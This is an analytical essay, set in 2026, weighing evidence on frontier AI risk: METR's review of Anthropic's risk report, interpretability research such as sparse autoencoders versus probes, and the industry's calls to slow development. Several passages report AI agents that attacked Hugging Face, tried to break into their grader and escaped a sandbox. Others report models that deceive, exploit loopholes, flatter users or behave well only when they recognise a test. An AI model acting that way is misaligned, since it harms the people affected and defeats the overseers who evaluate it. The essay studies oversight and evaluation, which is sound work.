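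In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on October 20. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and credited the safeguards and alignment training much less. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

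This review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, under terms that predated the embedded team. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic checked the text before publication. That gives some reassurance that the published criticism is what METR thought.

Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that can cause one, tries to, and gets past the safeguards. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the risk.

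| What keeps the risk low | Model is capable | It tries | Safeguards fail | Risk now | Risk once a model is certainly capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly alignment and safeguards | 50% | 2% | 20% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Mainly limited capability | 2% | 20% | 50% | 0.2% | 10% |

Two assessors with these views would both report a risk of 0.2 percent today. Once they were certain a model was capable, one would put the risk at 0.4 percent and the other at 10 percent. The real difference could be larger, because a more capable model may also be better at evading safeguards. Someone who knew only that both had judged the risk low would not see the disagreement until it was urgent.

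If METR is right, its agreement with Anthropic is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but has little bearing on their successors. Each new model would need a new judgment about its capability, and those judgments are becoming harder to make. METR had already run out of tasks hard enough to find the upper limit of Mythos 5, one of the models in the August report. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Even an evaluator with unusually good access may therefore be unsure whether a model has reached the threshold on which a framework's safeguards depend.

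### Copying a good practice and copying its faults

Amodei has long argued that companies should copy each other's safety measures, which he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). One way he encourages this is to ask recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. This is an executive's account of his own strategy, but the mechanism is plausible, and frameworks did spread quickly after Anthropic published the first one.

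Copying can also improve safety practices. Cotra reports that researchers at AI companies read their competitors' papers and risk reports to see how others handle problems such as monitoring, partly because sharing details privately with competitors is legally and socially difficult. A company that tries a borrowed method on its own models may find that it fails. If the company keeps the method after trying it, that adds evidence that the method works, just as followers add evidence when they would have objected to a false claim. Cotra complains that the public documents rarely contain enough detail for anyone to try a borrowed method properly.

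If a practice is good, it matters little for safety whether the second company invented it or borrowed it. But the difference matters to an outsider trying to decide whether the practice is good. It also matters when the practice has a flaw, because every company that copies it without checking copies the flaw too. For example, one company after another adopted the habit of testing finished models, which left outsiders poorly placed to notice what the models did before they were finished.

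A shared evaluator can have the same effect as a shared template. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found that four incidents of unauthorized access all occurred in tests built by one evaluation partner. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise. Using one assessor makes it easier to compare companies, but anything METR doesn't know to look for could go unnoticed at all four.

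Suppose that six companies share a fault, and that any one evaluator has a 30 percent chance of missing it. If each company hires a different evaluator and they make independent mistakes, the chance that all six miss the fault is

0.3⁶ ≈ 0.07%

If all six hire the same evaluator, or six evaluators who use the same method and make the same mistakes, the chance is 30 percent. One discovery would be enough to warn the whole industry if the evaluator could publish it.

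This suggests copying some parts of a framework and varying others. Companies could all accept the same duty to give outsiders access and publish results in the same form, so that people can compare them, while using evaluators with different training and methods. Anthropic's use of three partners is a step in this direction, though each examines a different danger, so they do not check one another's work. Hugging Face was in early talks to become another evaluator. Its policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. Repeatable tests let a second team check whether the first got it wrong.

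## Broad support for interpretability research

Safety frameworks and outside evaluations rely mostly on observing what a model does, which is a weak check if the model can recognize a test or conceal its aims. Interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behavior, might let evaluators look for problems directly. AI companies, safety researchers, advocacy groups and the US government have all supported more of this research.

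Programmers write ordinary software rule by rule, so they can usually find out why it did something. A language model is instead trained, a process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody knows in detail what those numbers do. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability research at the center of this debate, tries to reverse-engineer these numbers into steps that people can follow.

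Interpretability research could make AI safer if researchers found a pattern of internal activity that appears when a model does something dangerous, such as deceiving a user. They could strengthen or weaken the pattern to check whether it helps cause the behavior. They could then watch for the pattern before and after release, or retrain the model. The plan fails if they miss or misread the pattern, or if the model can produce the same behavior in another way.

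### Who supports it, and for what

*Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the nonprofit FAR AI, draws on interviews with 17 AI safety specialists between March 2023 and February 2024. One question was which research would do most to reduce existential risk. Mechanistic interpretability was the most popular answer, with six people in favor and two against. The sample was small, and everyone in it already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously.

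Even these specialists had different hopes for interpretability. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, thought it was the only way to rule out deception completely. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, classed it as "big if true." Others wanted to use it to monitor deployed models or to work out what went wrong after an accident. Ajeya Cotra thought that tests of outward behavior could supply up to 85 percent of what was needed, and doubted there was time for the breakthroughs interpretability required.

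In April 2025 Amodei made the case for interpretability to a wider audience in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted an "MRI for AI", a checkup that would probably find a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He said Anthropic aimed to use interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He also said Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage in industries that need explanations for decisions, such as mortgage lending, and invited competitors who disliked this to invest more in it.

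The US government added its support that July, when the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* included a section on breakthroughs in interpretability, control and robustness. Unpredictable models are hard to use in defense and other work "where lives are at stake", according to the plan's text as reproduced in *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary by the think tank CNAS. The plan recommended a program led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The Federation of American Scientists wanted the government to favor interpretable systems when it buys AI, especially for high-stakes uses.

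| Supporter | Intended use | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Rule out deception | No deceptive model passes the check |
| Amodei | Find many kinds of fault | The check finds most faults, including unexpected ones |
| Action Plan | Make AI predictable enough for defense | Predictions hold in unfamiliar situations |
| Federation of American Scientists | Buy systems that people can understand | Explanations match what the system computes |

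One tool could pass some of these tests and fail others. A scan that finds 60 percent of faults would be a useful checkup, but a clean result would not rule out deception. The government and Hubinger may also want to use the same research to support opposite decisions, since the government hopes to put AI into more high-stakes work and Hubinger wants a reason to keep some models out of use.

The supporters also learned about the problem from some of the same people. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* described many of the plan's provisions as part of an emerging bipartisan consensus. Days after the plan appeared, the American Enterprise Institute's commentary *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) listed interpretability among the areas that might need more federal involvement, and quoted an Anthropic blog post to explain why. The researchers were closely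 connected too. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) had coauthors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, METR and several universities.

### Splitting a model's activity into features

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as the model processes text. Early researchers hoped that each number, or neuron, would stand for one concept. A few did, but Amodei recalls that most responded to an incoherent mixture of words and ideas. Models seem to store more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, an arrangement called superposition.

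A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller program that tries to undo this mixing. It converts a list of activations, x, into a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from the few that are not. If x̂ is the rebuilt list, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term penalizes lost information, and the second penalizes using many features at once. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance, so they find out afterward what each feature seems to represent, usually by having a language model describe the passages that activate it.

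Anthropic used this method to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. When its researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations. That is good evidence that some features influence behavior. But Amodei suspected that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, in which case the 30 million would be about 3 percent of them.

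The training objective for sparse autoencoders doesn't reward features for matching the concepts a model uses, and researchers have no list of those concepts to check the features against. An autoencoder might reconstruct activations well but divide them in a way that is useless for safety. Several teams therefore compared sparse autoencoders with simpler tools on practical tasks.

### Tests against simpler tools

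Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team reported using them to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. They compared this method with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags the request if the total is high enough. The probe learns its weights from examples that people have labeled as harmful or harmless.

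The team used 4,046 examples for training and kept 3,850 others for the hardest test. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training. Some harmless requests looked harmful, for instance because they asked the model to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The hardest test used jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training.

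Probes built from a few autoencoder features did worse on these new examples than an ordinary probe, which uses every activation. The researchers had expected the reverse, because an ordinary probe can easily pick up accidental patterns, while a handful of clear concepts should carry over to new cases. On the new examples, the ordinary probe ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one more than 99.9 percent of the time. Probes that used a single feature could not fit even the training examples, and probes that used about 20 did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones.

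Training the autoencoders further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders also seemed to discard relevant information. When the team trained an ordinary probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, its score on the new examples fell by about 0.04 to 0.05.

They did help find a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team fixed this before the final comparison, and the correction probably helped the ordinary probe too.

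Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader test with 113 sets of labeled text. The tasks ranged from recognizing front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. The researchers tested whether adding autoencoder probes to five standard methods would improve results. For each task, they chose the method that did best on one portion of the data and scored it on another. They chose the autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding the probes slightly lowered average performance.

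Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in ways that should have favored clear concepts. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, mislabeled up to half of the examples, or changed the prompts, for instance by translating them. The autoencoders gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recalled that promising results kept disappearing once they found a stronger method to compare against, which discouraged them "because we really wanted SAEs [sparse autoencoders] to win".

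Controlling a model is a different job from detecting a concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both, with 500 concepts at each of four places in two models. To test control, they tried to make a model work a given concept into its answers. Another model then scored each answer from 0 to 2 for its use of the concept (a), its relevance to the instruction (b) and its fluency (c). The overall score was

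3 ÷ (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

so scores of 1, 2 and 2 gave 1.5, and a zero on any of them gave zero overall. This prevents a method from doing well by making a model babble about bridges. Simply asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by further training of the model. At detection, the best methods included subtracting the average activations of examples without the concept from those of examples with it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either job.

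These three results are not fully independent. All the teams used Google's Gemma 2 models and a collection of autoencoders that Google DeepMind had released, and Nanda was an author of the first two. A defect in that collection might have affected every result. But Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with a Llama model and a different set of autoencoders. Smith and colleagues also noted that Apollo Research had found ordinary probes better at detecting deceptive behavior.

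Other results were more favorable. Smith and colleagues cited a study by Anthropic researchers in which autoencoders had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology. The dispute over control reopened when *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reported that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple methods on AxBench. Autoencoders may therefore prove more useful than the 2025 results suggested, but whether they do better than other methods seems to depend on the task and on how researchers set them up.

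The comparisons also gave the simpler detection methods labeled examples, which a safety team might lack. A probe needs examples of what it is meant to detect. Developers can collect plenty of harmful requests, but they may have no examples of the particular way a future model deceives them. Sparse autoencoders appeal to safety researchers partly because they might reveal a problem nobody had thought to label, but none of the three comparisons tested this directly.

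### Finding a planted fault

Anthropic's blind auditing exercise came closer. In Amodei's account, a "red team" deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a habit of exploiting loopholes in its tasks, and several "blue teams" then tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of those used interpretability tools productively.

This is better evidence for Amodei's purpose than a score on labeled text, because the teams did not know which fault to look for. But they did know there was one. An auditor of a real model may be looking for a serious fault that isn't there, and has to decide when to stop. A real fault may also be harder to recognize than one people designed.

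To learn how much the tools contributed, researchers would have to compare teams that had them with equally skilled teams that did not. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 percent of teams find the fault with the tools and 50 percent find it without them. Most of the teams that succeeded with the tools would then have succeeded without them. A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, an essay that Nanda published soon after Amodei's, observed that methods using only a model's text had also looked powerful in auditing research, but worried that this was because nobody had trained the test models hard to appear friendly, as companies do with real chatbots. If so, methods that examine a model's internals could have a larger advantage in practice than in the laboratory.

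### Hendrycks's objection

Dan Hendrycks, who had organized the 2023 extinction statement, thought the whole program was unpromising. Hendrycks and Hiscott (May 2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that meteorologists don't forecast rain by following each molecule. A leading model takes up terabytes, while an explanation short enough for a person to grasp might take up a kilobyte. Such an explanation would have to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

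Hendrycks and Hiscott also pointed to a decade of disappointments. One technique highlighted the parts of an image that supposedly determined a model's decision, but a 2020 study found that the highlights barely changed when researchers replaced parts of the model with random numbers. In 2021 researchers found a neuron in a language model that seemed to have a clear meaning, but it responded to something else when they tried another set of sentences. Hendrycks and Hiscott judged the returns "roughly nonexistent" and wanted to move resources elsewhere.

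The argument about compression is strongest against Hubinger's hope of ruling out deception, because a summary that omits rare cases cannot show that a model never deceives anyone. It is weaker against using interpretability as a checkup, since a doctor can find a tumor without explaining the whole body. Smith and colleagues similarly thought that an approximate understanding might be enough to detect a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims.

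Hendrycks had a stake in the dispute because he had helped to develop the approach he preferred, representation engineering, which studies patterns across many neurons without tracing each part. The DeepMind result he used counts against one way of looking inside a model and in favor of another, because the linear probe that beat the autoencoders also uses a model's internal activity. The newsletter version of the article blurred this distinction by describing Google DeepMind as giving less priority to mechanistic interpretability, whereas the website version refers only to sparse autoencoders. AxBench did not clearly favor representation engineering either. It included a technique from that field, and prompting beat every existing method at control.

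In the forum thread *SAE vs. RepE*, one participant replied to Hendrycks that researchers could use both approaches, and cited Anthropic's work on how a model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Anthropic had found features for Texas that led the model to answer "Austin". Another participant noted that to replace Texas with China in the model's processing, the researchers had multiplied the Texas features by −2. If those features represented only Texas, switching them off should have been enough. This suggested that the features were real but not cleanly separated.

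Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher and a co-author of AxBench, answered skeptics more generally in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). He argued that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed systems that people built. He listed cases in which studying a network's internals had led to better models, but conceded that he had no success story for safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering toward users, people noticed the problem from its behavior and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found the cause by examining the model's internals. Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely on aggressive behavioral tests in the near term and treat interpretability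 as a long-term investment.

Nanda's essay had already taken a middle position. He had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to make very reliable safeguards, but no longer thought it would provide them. Researchers who find no sign of deception cannot easily rule out that they missed one. But he thought interpretability could add a "de-correlated signal", meaning that its mistakes might differ from those of other tests. Suppose that behavioral tests miss 30 percent of deceptive models and an interpretability check misses 50 percent. If their mistakes are independent, only 15 percent of deceptive models get past both. If the interpretability check misses every model that the behavioral tests miss, the figure stays at 30 percent.

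### From ambitious explanations to practical audits

By December 2025 Nanda's team had decided to stop aiming for complete explanations of models and instead choose work it could test on current ones (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). Nanda's example was Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet, a commercial model, recognizes when it is being evaluated. Auditors can use a simple technique called steering, which adds a pattern to a model's activations or subtracts one. If they weaken the pattern that accompanies recognizing a test and the model then behaves worse, it may have behaved well before partly because it recognized the test. Nanda reported that simple steering was more effective here than complex methods.

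This is a real use for interpretability, since the most common kind of evaluation doesn't work on a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test. But it is narrower than a brain scan, because auditors have to suspect the problem first and then find a pattern that really corresponds to it.

The evidence from late 2026 does not show that Anthropic had reached its goal for 2027. In October 2026, METR doubted whether the company could detect a higher risk of misalignment. Those doubts were about Anthropic's methods as a whole, not just interpretability, but METR would have had much less reason for them if Anthropic had a scan that reliably detected most model problems.

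### Many endorsements and one negative result

Supporters of interpretability research were right that models are opaque, and even Hendrycks agrees. The supporters' agreement is reasonable evidence that the research was worth funding. It is cheap compared with the harm it might prevent, and it has produced useful tools, including some that nobody expected to beat the alternatives. But broad support is almost no evidence that interpretability would detect dangerous behavior, because people can sensibly fund a project they expect to fail. Someone who gives it a 10 percent chance of success may support it as readily as someone who gives it 90 percent.

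An invented example shows how one negative result can outweigh many such endorsements. Take the claim that sparse autoencoders detect harmful requests better than simple probes do. Suppose that each supporter of the research is only slightly more likely to endorse it if the claim is true, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Now suppose that a team with years of work in the method would report a defeat 5 percent of the time if the claim were true and 40 percent of the time if it were false, since some teams would quietly drop a disappointing project. That report divides the odds by eight. Because

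1.1²² ≈ 8.1

it would take 22 independent endorsements to cancel it, and the actual supporters were far from independent.

A skeptical team's report would be weaker evidence, because skeptics might give up on the method too early and so report failure fairly often even if the claim were true. The DeepMind team had the skill and the motive to make autoencoders work, and it tried several ways of retraining them before accepting the result. It had also predicted where they would outperform other methods. This resembles agreement against interest, though the team's loss was limited because it could move on to other research and had found a tool that worked and took little compute.

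Smith and colleagues interpreted their result cautiously, writing that no single negative result should change anyone's mind very much about sparse autoencoders, because nobody yet knew which tasks suit them. They gave the method less priority because several studies together had been disappointing and there were few convincing successes, but they still expected it to be useful in some situations. Nanda has since told 80,000 Hours that he has "become a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring. His support for probes is better evidence than the field's earlier enthusiasm for autoencoders, because his team first tested probes expecting them to lose.

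## The calls of 2026 to slow frontier AI

An AI company gives up little by supporting interpretability research, but it could lose its place in the market by slowing its own work. Within nine hours on Saturday, September 12, 2026, leaders of the four biggest AI developers all called for slower progress. But Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that their companies "rarely agree on anything".

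### Nine hours in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time. He wanted companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets.

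Amodei's plan had three steps. First, every frontier developer would accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic promised to do at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made cooperation difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei said none of this meant halting training.

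He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because developers would not have known what to do with the extra time. Studying the risks of that year's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 could deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers could study them to learn how such behavior arises and how to prevent it.

| Time (Eastern) | Who responded | Words | What the words endorsed |
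|---|---|---|---|
| About 11 a.m. | Elon Musk | "Dario is right" | The essay in general, but no particular measure |
| 12:30 p.m. | Sam Altman | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | Slower development, at no stated speed |
| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis | The essay "points towards the right path forward" | The direction, with the details still to work out |

Berkowitz considered Musk's reply a shock because Musk had stayed out of the industry's previous calls for a slowdown, although he had signed the 2023 pause letter. Altman went further than the other two. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would accept them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting.

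Altman's explanation of pacing shows how little anyone committed to by endorsing it. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes him as saying that progress would remain rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be", because safety measures such as monitoring have significant costs. By that definition, any developer that spends money on safety instead of capabilities is already pacing the frontier to some extent. The four leaders agreed that development should be slower, but none said how much.

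### Shared evidence and shared pressure

All four had seen the same alarming events. In the Hugging Face incident, the swarm of OpenAI's agents had also tried to break into the system that graded them. METR investigated, and Amodei linked to its findings when he called the swarm a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. The damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet. He added that less severe incidents had occurred at other companies, including his own.

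Other events gave the executives reasons to speak up that week. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a dire warning about AI. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and Berkowitz reported that members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with the threat. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, which gave any executive who feared such a law a motive to propose a milder one.

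The incident and the political pressure affect the weight of the agreement in different ways. An executive who changed his mind because of the incident was responding to real evidence about the risk, and outsiders could examine the same evidence. The main danger here is counting it more than once. Suppose, with an invented figure, that the incident triples the odds that rogue agents will someday cause serious damage. Someone who has read about the incident should triple the odds once. If she triples them again for each of four executives who were reacting to it, she multiplies them by

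3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243

The executives' agreement should move her only to the extent that they know things she doesn't.

Each company can observe how much its own models speed up its research, so some of their evidence comes from different models and different staff. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) reported that many staff at Anthropic and at OpenAI now think it would be unsafe to release the strongest models their companies have in-house. Agreement on the diagnosis therefore has some support beyond the incident that everyone saw.

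Political pressure, by contrast, could have produced the same statements even if slowing down were useless. It helps explain the timing of the executives' statements more than their content, and Amodei's essay gave the other three something to endorse within hours. Altman was not simply repeating Amodei, because days before the essay OpenAI had published a statement supporting international work on deciding when development should "slow or stop". But OpenAI wrote that statement in the same tense period, so political pressure may have influenced it too.

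The companies' plans from June help separate old beliefs from new ones. In OpenAI's plan, the evaluator could not block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes. Eight days later, Amodei called for a government agency that could block a dangerous model, so September's pressures cannot explain his support for binding rules. They might help explain his call for a slowdown, since he wrote that he had become convinced of the need for one only over the previous few months.

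### Who gains from a slowdown

David Sacks, the Trump adviser who later praised the White House accord, answered the executives that same Saturday night by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down before any law required it. If they did not, he wrote, their statements would turn out to be "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

When Amodei published a second essay on November 30, Sacks repeated the charge. He argued that the proposed rules impose fixed costs that large companies can absorb but that don't work for the many small custom models businesses are adopting. However, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Most makers of small custom models would have nothing to comply with. A startup trying to reach the frontier would have to comply, and established companies have most reason to fear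 that kind of competitor. Safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify. If Congress extended the rules to cover them, Sacks's objection would become much stronger.

Two of Amodei's other positions are hard to reconcile with regulatory capture. He thinks states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he does not want compliance with an AI law to protect companies from lawsuits. A company writing rules for its own benefit would probably want one national standard and some legal protection. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with both positions in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, although he criticizes much else in Amodei's essay.

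Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei is sincere but is the wrong person to decide the pace of frontier AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he objects that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which was then ahead of OpenAI and preparing to go public. He expects the company to revise the plan whenever the plan gets in its way. He would rather see government agencies enforce rules and hold companies liable for harm. Without such enforcement, he expects embedded evaluators to become as deferential to AI companies as the accounting firm Arthur Andersen was to Enron, which it audited.

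Karpf goes too far when he says Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had asked for a government veto in June, and in November he wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". But Karpf's question about who decides would remain even if Congress passed such a law. If legislators start from a draft by the leading company, they may never consider rules the company left out.

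Whether a slowdown helps the leader depends on its form. The leader stays ahead if every company must wait the same number of days, but the others can catch up if no company may exceed a fixed level of capability. In September nobody had chosen between these forms, so each executive could imagine the one that suited him. Support from the trailing companies is therefore weaker evidence for the proposal than it first appears.

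Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, and Parekh lists Jensen Huang of Nvidia as a dissenter. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train larger models, so it could lose sales if they slowed down. Huang's opposition is therefore only weak evidence against a slowdown, much less informative than his support would have been.

### How much time China allows

Critics also argue that a slowdown would let China catch up. Berkowitz saw no sign of a similar change of mind in China. Amodei accepts that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down on their own. If they slowed by more than that lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

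In September Amodei hoped that slowing down might give safety work "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. But in November he wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By that estimate, American companies acting alone could gain at most about a year, and probably less. To gain more time, they would need export controls that lengthen the lead or an agreement with China, both of which Amodei wants.

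He ranked possible agreements by difficulty. According to ABC News, he thought governments could most easily agree to ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country able to deter the other. So far the White House has taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which is much less ambitious than a speed limit.

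The China objection is therefore a stronger argument for keeping a slowdown short than for rejecting one. A six-week delay would use up about 12 percent of a 12-month lead, or 23 percent of a 6-month lead.

### What the companies gave up

Sacks had asked for voluntary action, and both companies took some. OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models after one of its agents escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems. The pause lasted from September 20 to October 1, according to OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI said that it paused "at a real competitive cost", as reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

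This pause began eight days after Altman's endorsement, but the escape explains it better, since even a company that saw no need for a general slowdown might stop work to find out how an agent got out. Altman also announced on September 12 that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year, because it had too much safety work to do. Postponing a share sale may be expensive, but a company can do it without slowing model development.

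Anthropic's delay is better evidence because no incident forced it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft and to improve its alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

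Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse. Parekh reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. Its staff and models found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Readers of StanislavKrym's post disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up by delaying. One asked whether the company might have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its computers for the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another answered that if Anthropic were deceiving the public this way, an employee would probably expose it. The staff transfer is harder to explain as part of a normal cycle, since a company loses some progress when its senior capability researchers work on something else.

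Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic made its stock market debut on November 19 after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, as Ortutay reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Eleven days later Amodei disclosed the delay, and the shares were up about 8 percent in early trading. Many things can move a share price on one morning. But if investors reward caution, a delay costs a company less and so is weaker evidence of what its leaders believe. It would also mean companies can afford to slow down more than they think.

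Competitors probably gained something from both delays. OpenAI's pause gave its rivals up to 11 extra days, and Anthropic's gave them at least six weeks. Because OpenAI had lost time too, Anthropic lost less ground to its closest rival than six weeks would suggest. Neither company made its delay conditional on others doing the same. Sacks had said that failing to act voluntarily would prove his charge, so by his own test both companies deserved some credit.

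### The waiting period

Amodei's essay of November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned his plan into an outline for a law with five parts:

- Companies would assess a model's risks when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as before release.
- A government agency or licensed outsiders would test models and could block both releases and internal training.
- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
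- A much more capable new model could not help to improve later models until a waiting period had passed.
- Models above certain capability thresholds could go no further without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period was the newest part. Amodei suggested starting with 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen. Anthropic would start with a voluntary wait of 14 days, during which its staff could still use the new model for safety and security research. That is about a sixth to a quarter of what Amodei recommends for the whole industry, which suggests how much he will risk while his rivals remain free to continue.

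Olle Häggström, who thinks the companies should stop unilaterally, considered a 14-day wait absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he assumed that six more generations of models would lead to one that nobody could control. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then postpone disaster by 84 days.

Even 84 days may be too generous, as Häggström suspected, because people and older models continue their research during each wait. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model would let a company do research 1.5 times as fast. In 14 days without it, the company completes work that would have taken

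14 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 9.3 days

with it. The wait therefore costs the company only about 4.7 days. A 90-day wait would cost 30 days. Now suppose that the new model would make research ten times as fast. The 14-day wait would cost 12.6 days and the 90-day wait 81.

So a waiting period barely slows ordinary progress but has a much larger effect when each new model greatly speeds up work on the next. That fits Amodei's stated aim of preventing self-improvement "from accelerating out of control". It is a poor fit for anyone who wants development to slow substantially now.

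### Limits relative to people

A few hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before crossing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

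Constantin noted that the proposal did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), the education technology writer Stephen Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That fairly describes what OpenAI had agreed to by then, but the company had also suggested how to measure progress toward a limit and had published its own results even though they could help competitors.

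The measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Suppose that a model reads a sentence one word at a time, and that it had given the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these probabilities is 1/64. The perplexity is

(1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8)^(−1/3) = 64^(1/3) = 4

On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity instead, which they call the loss and which falls whenever perplexity does.

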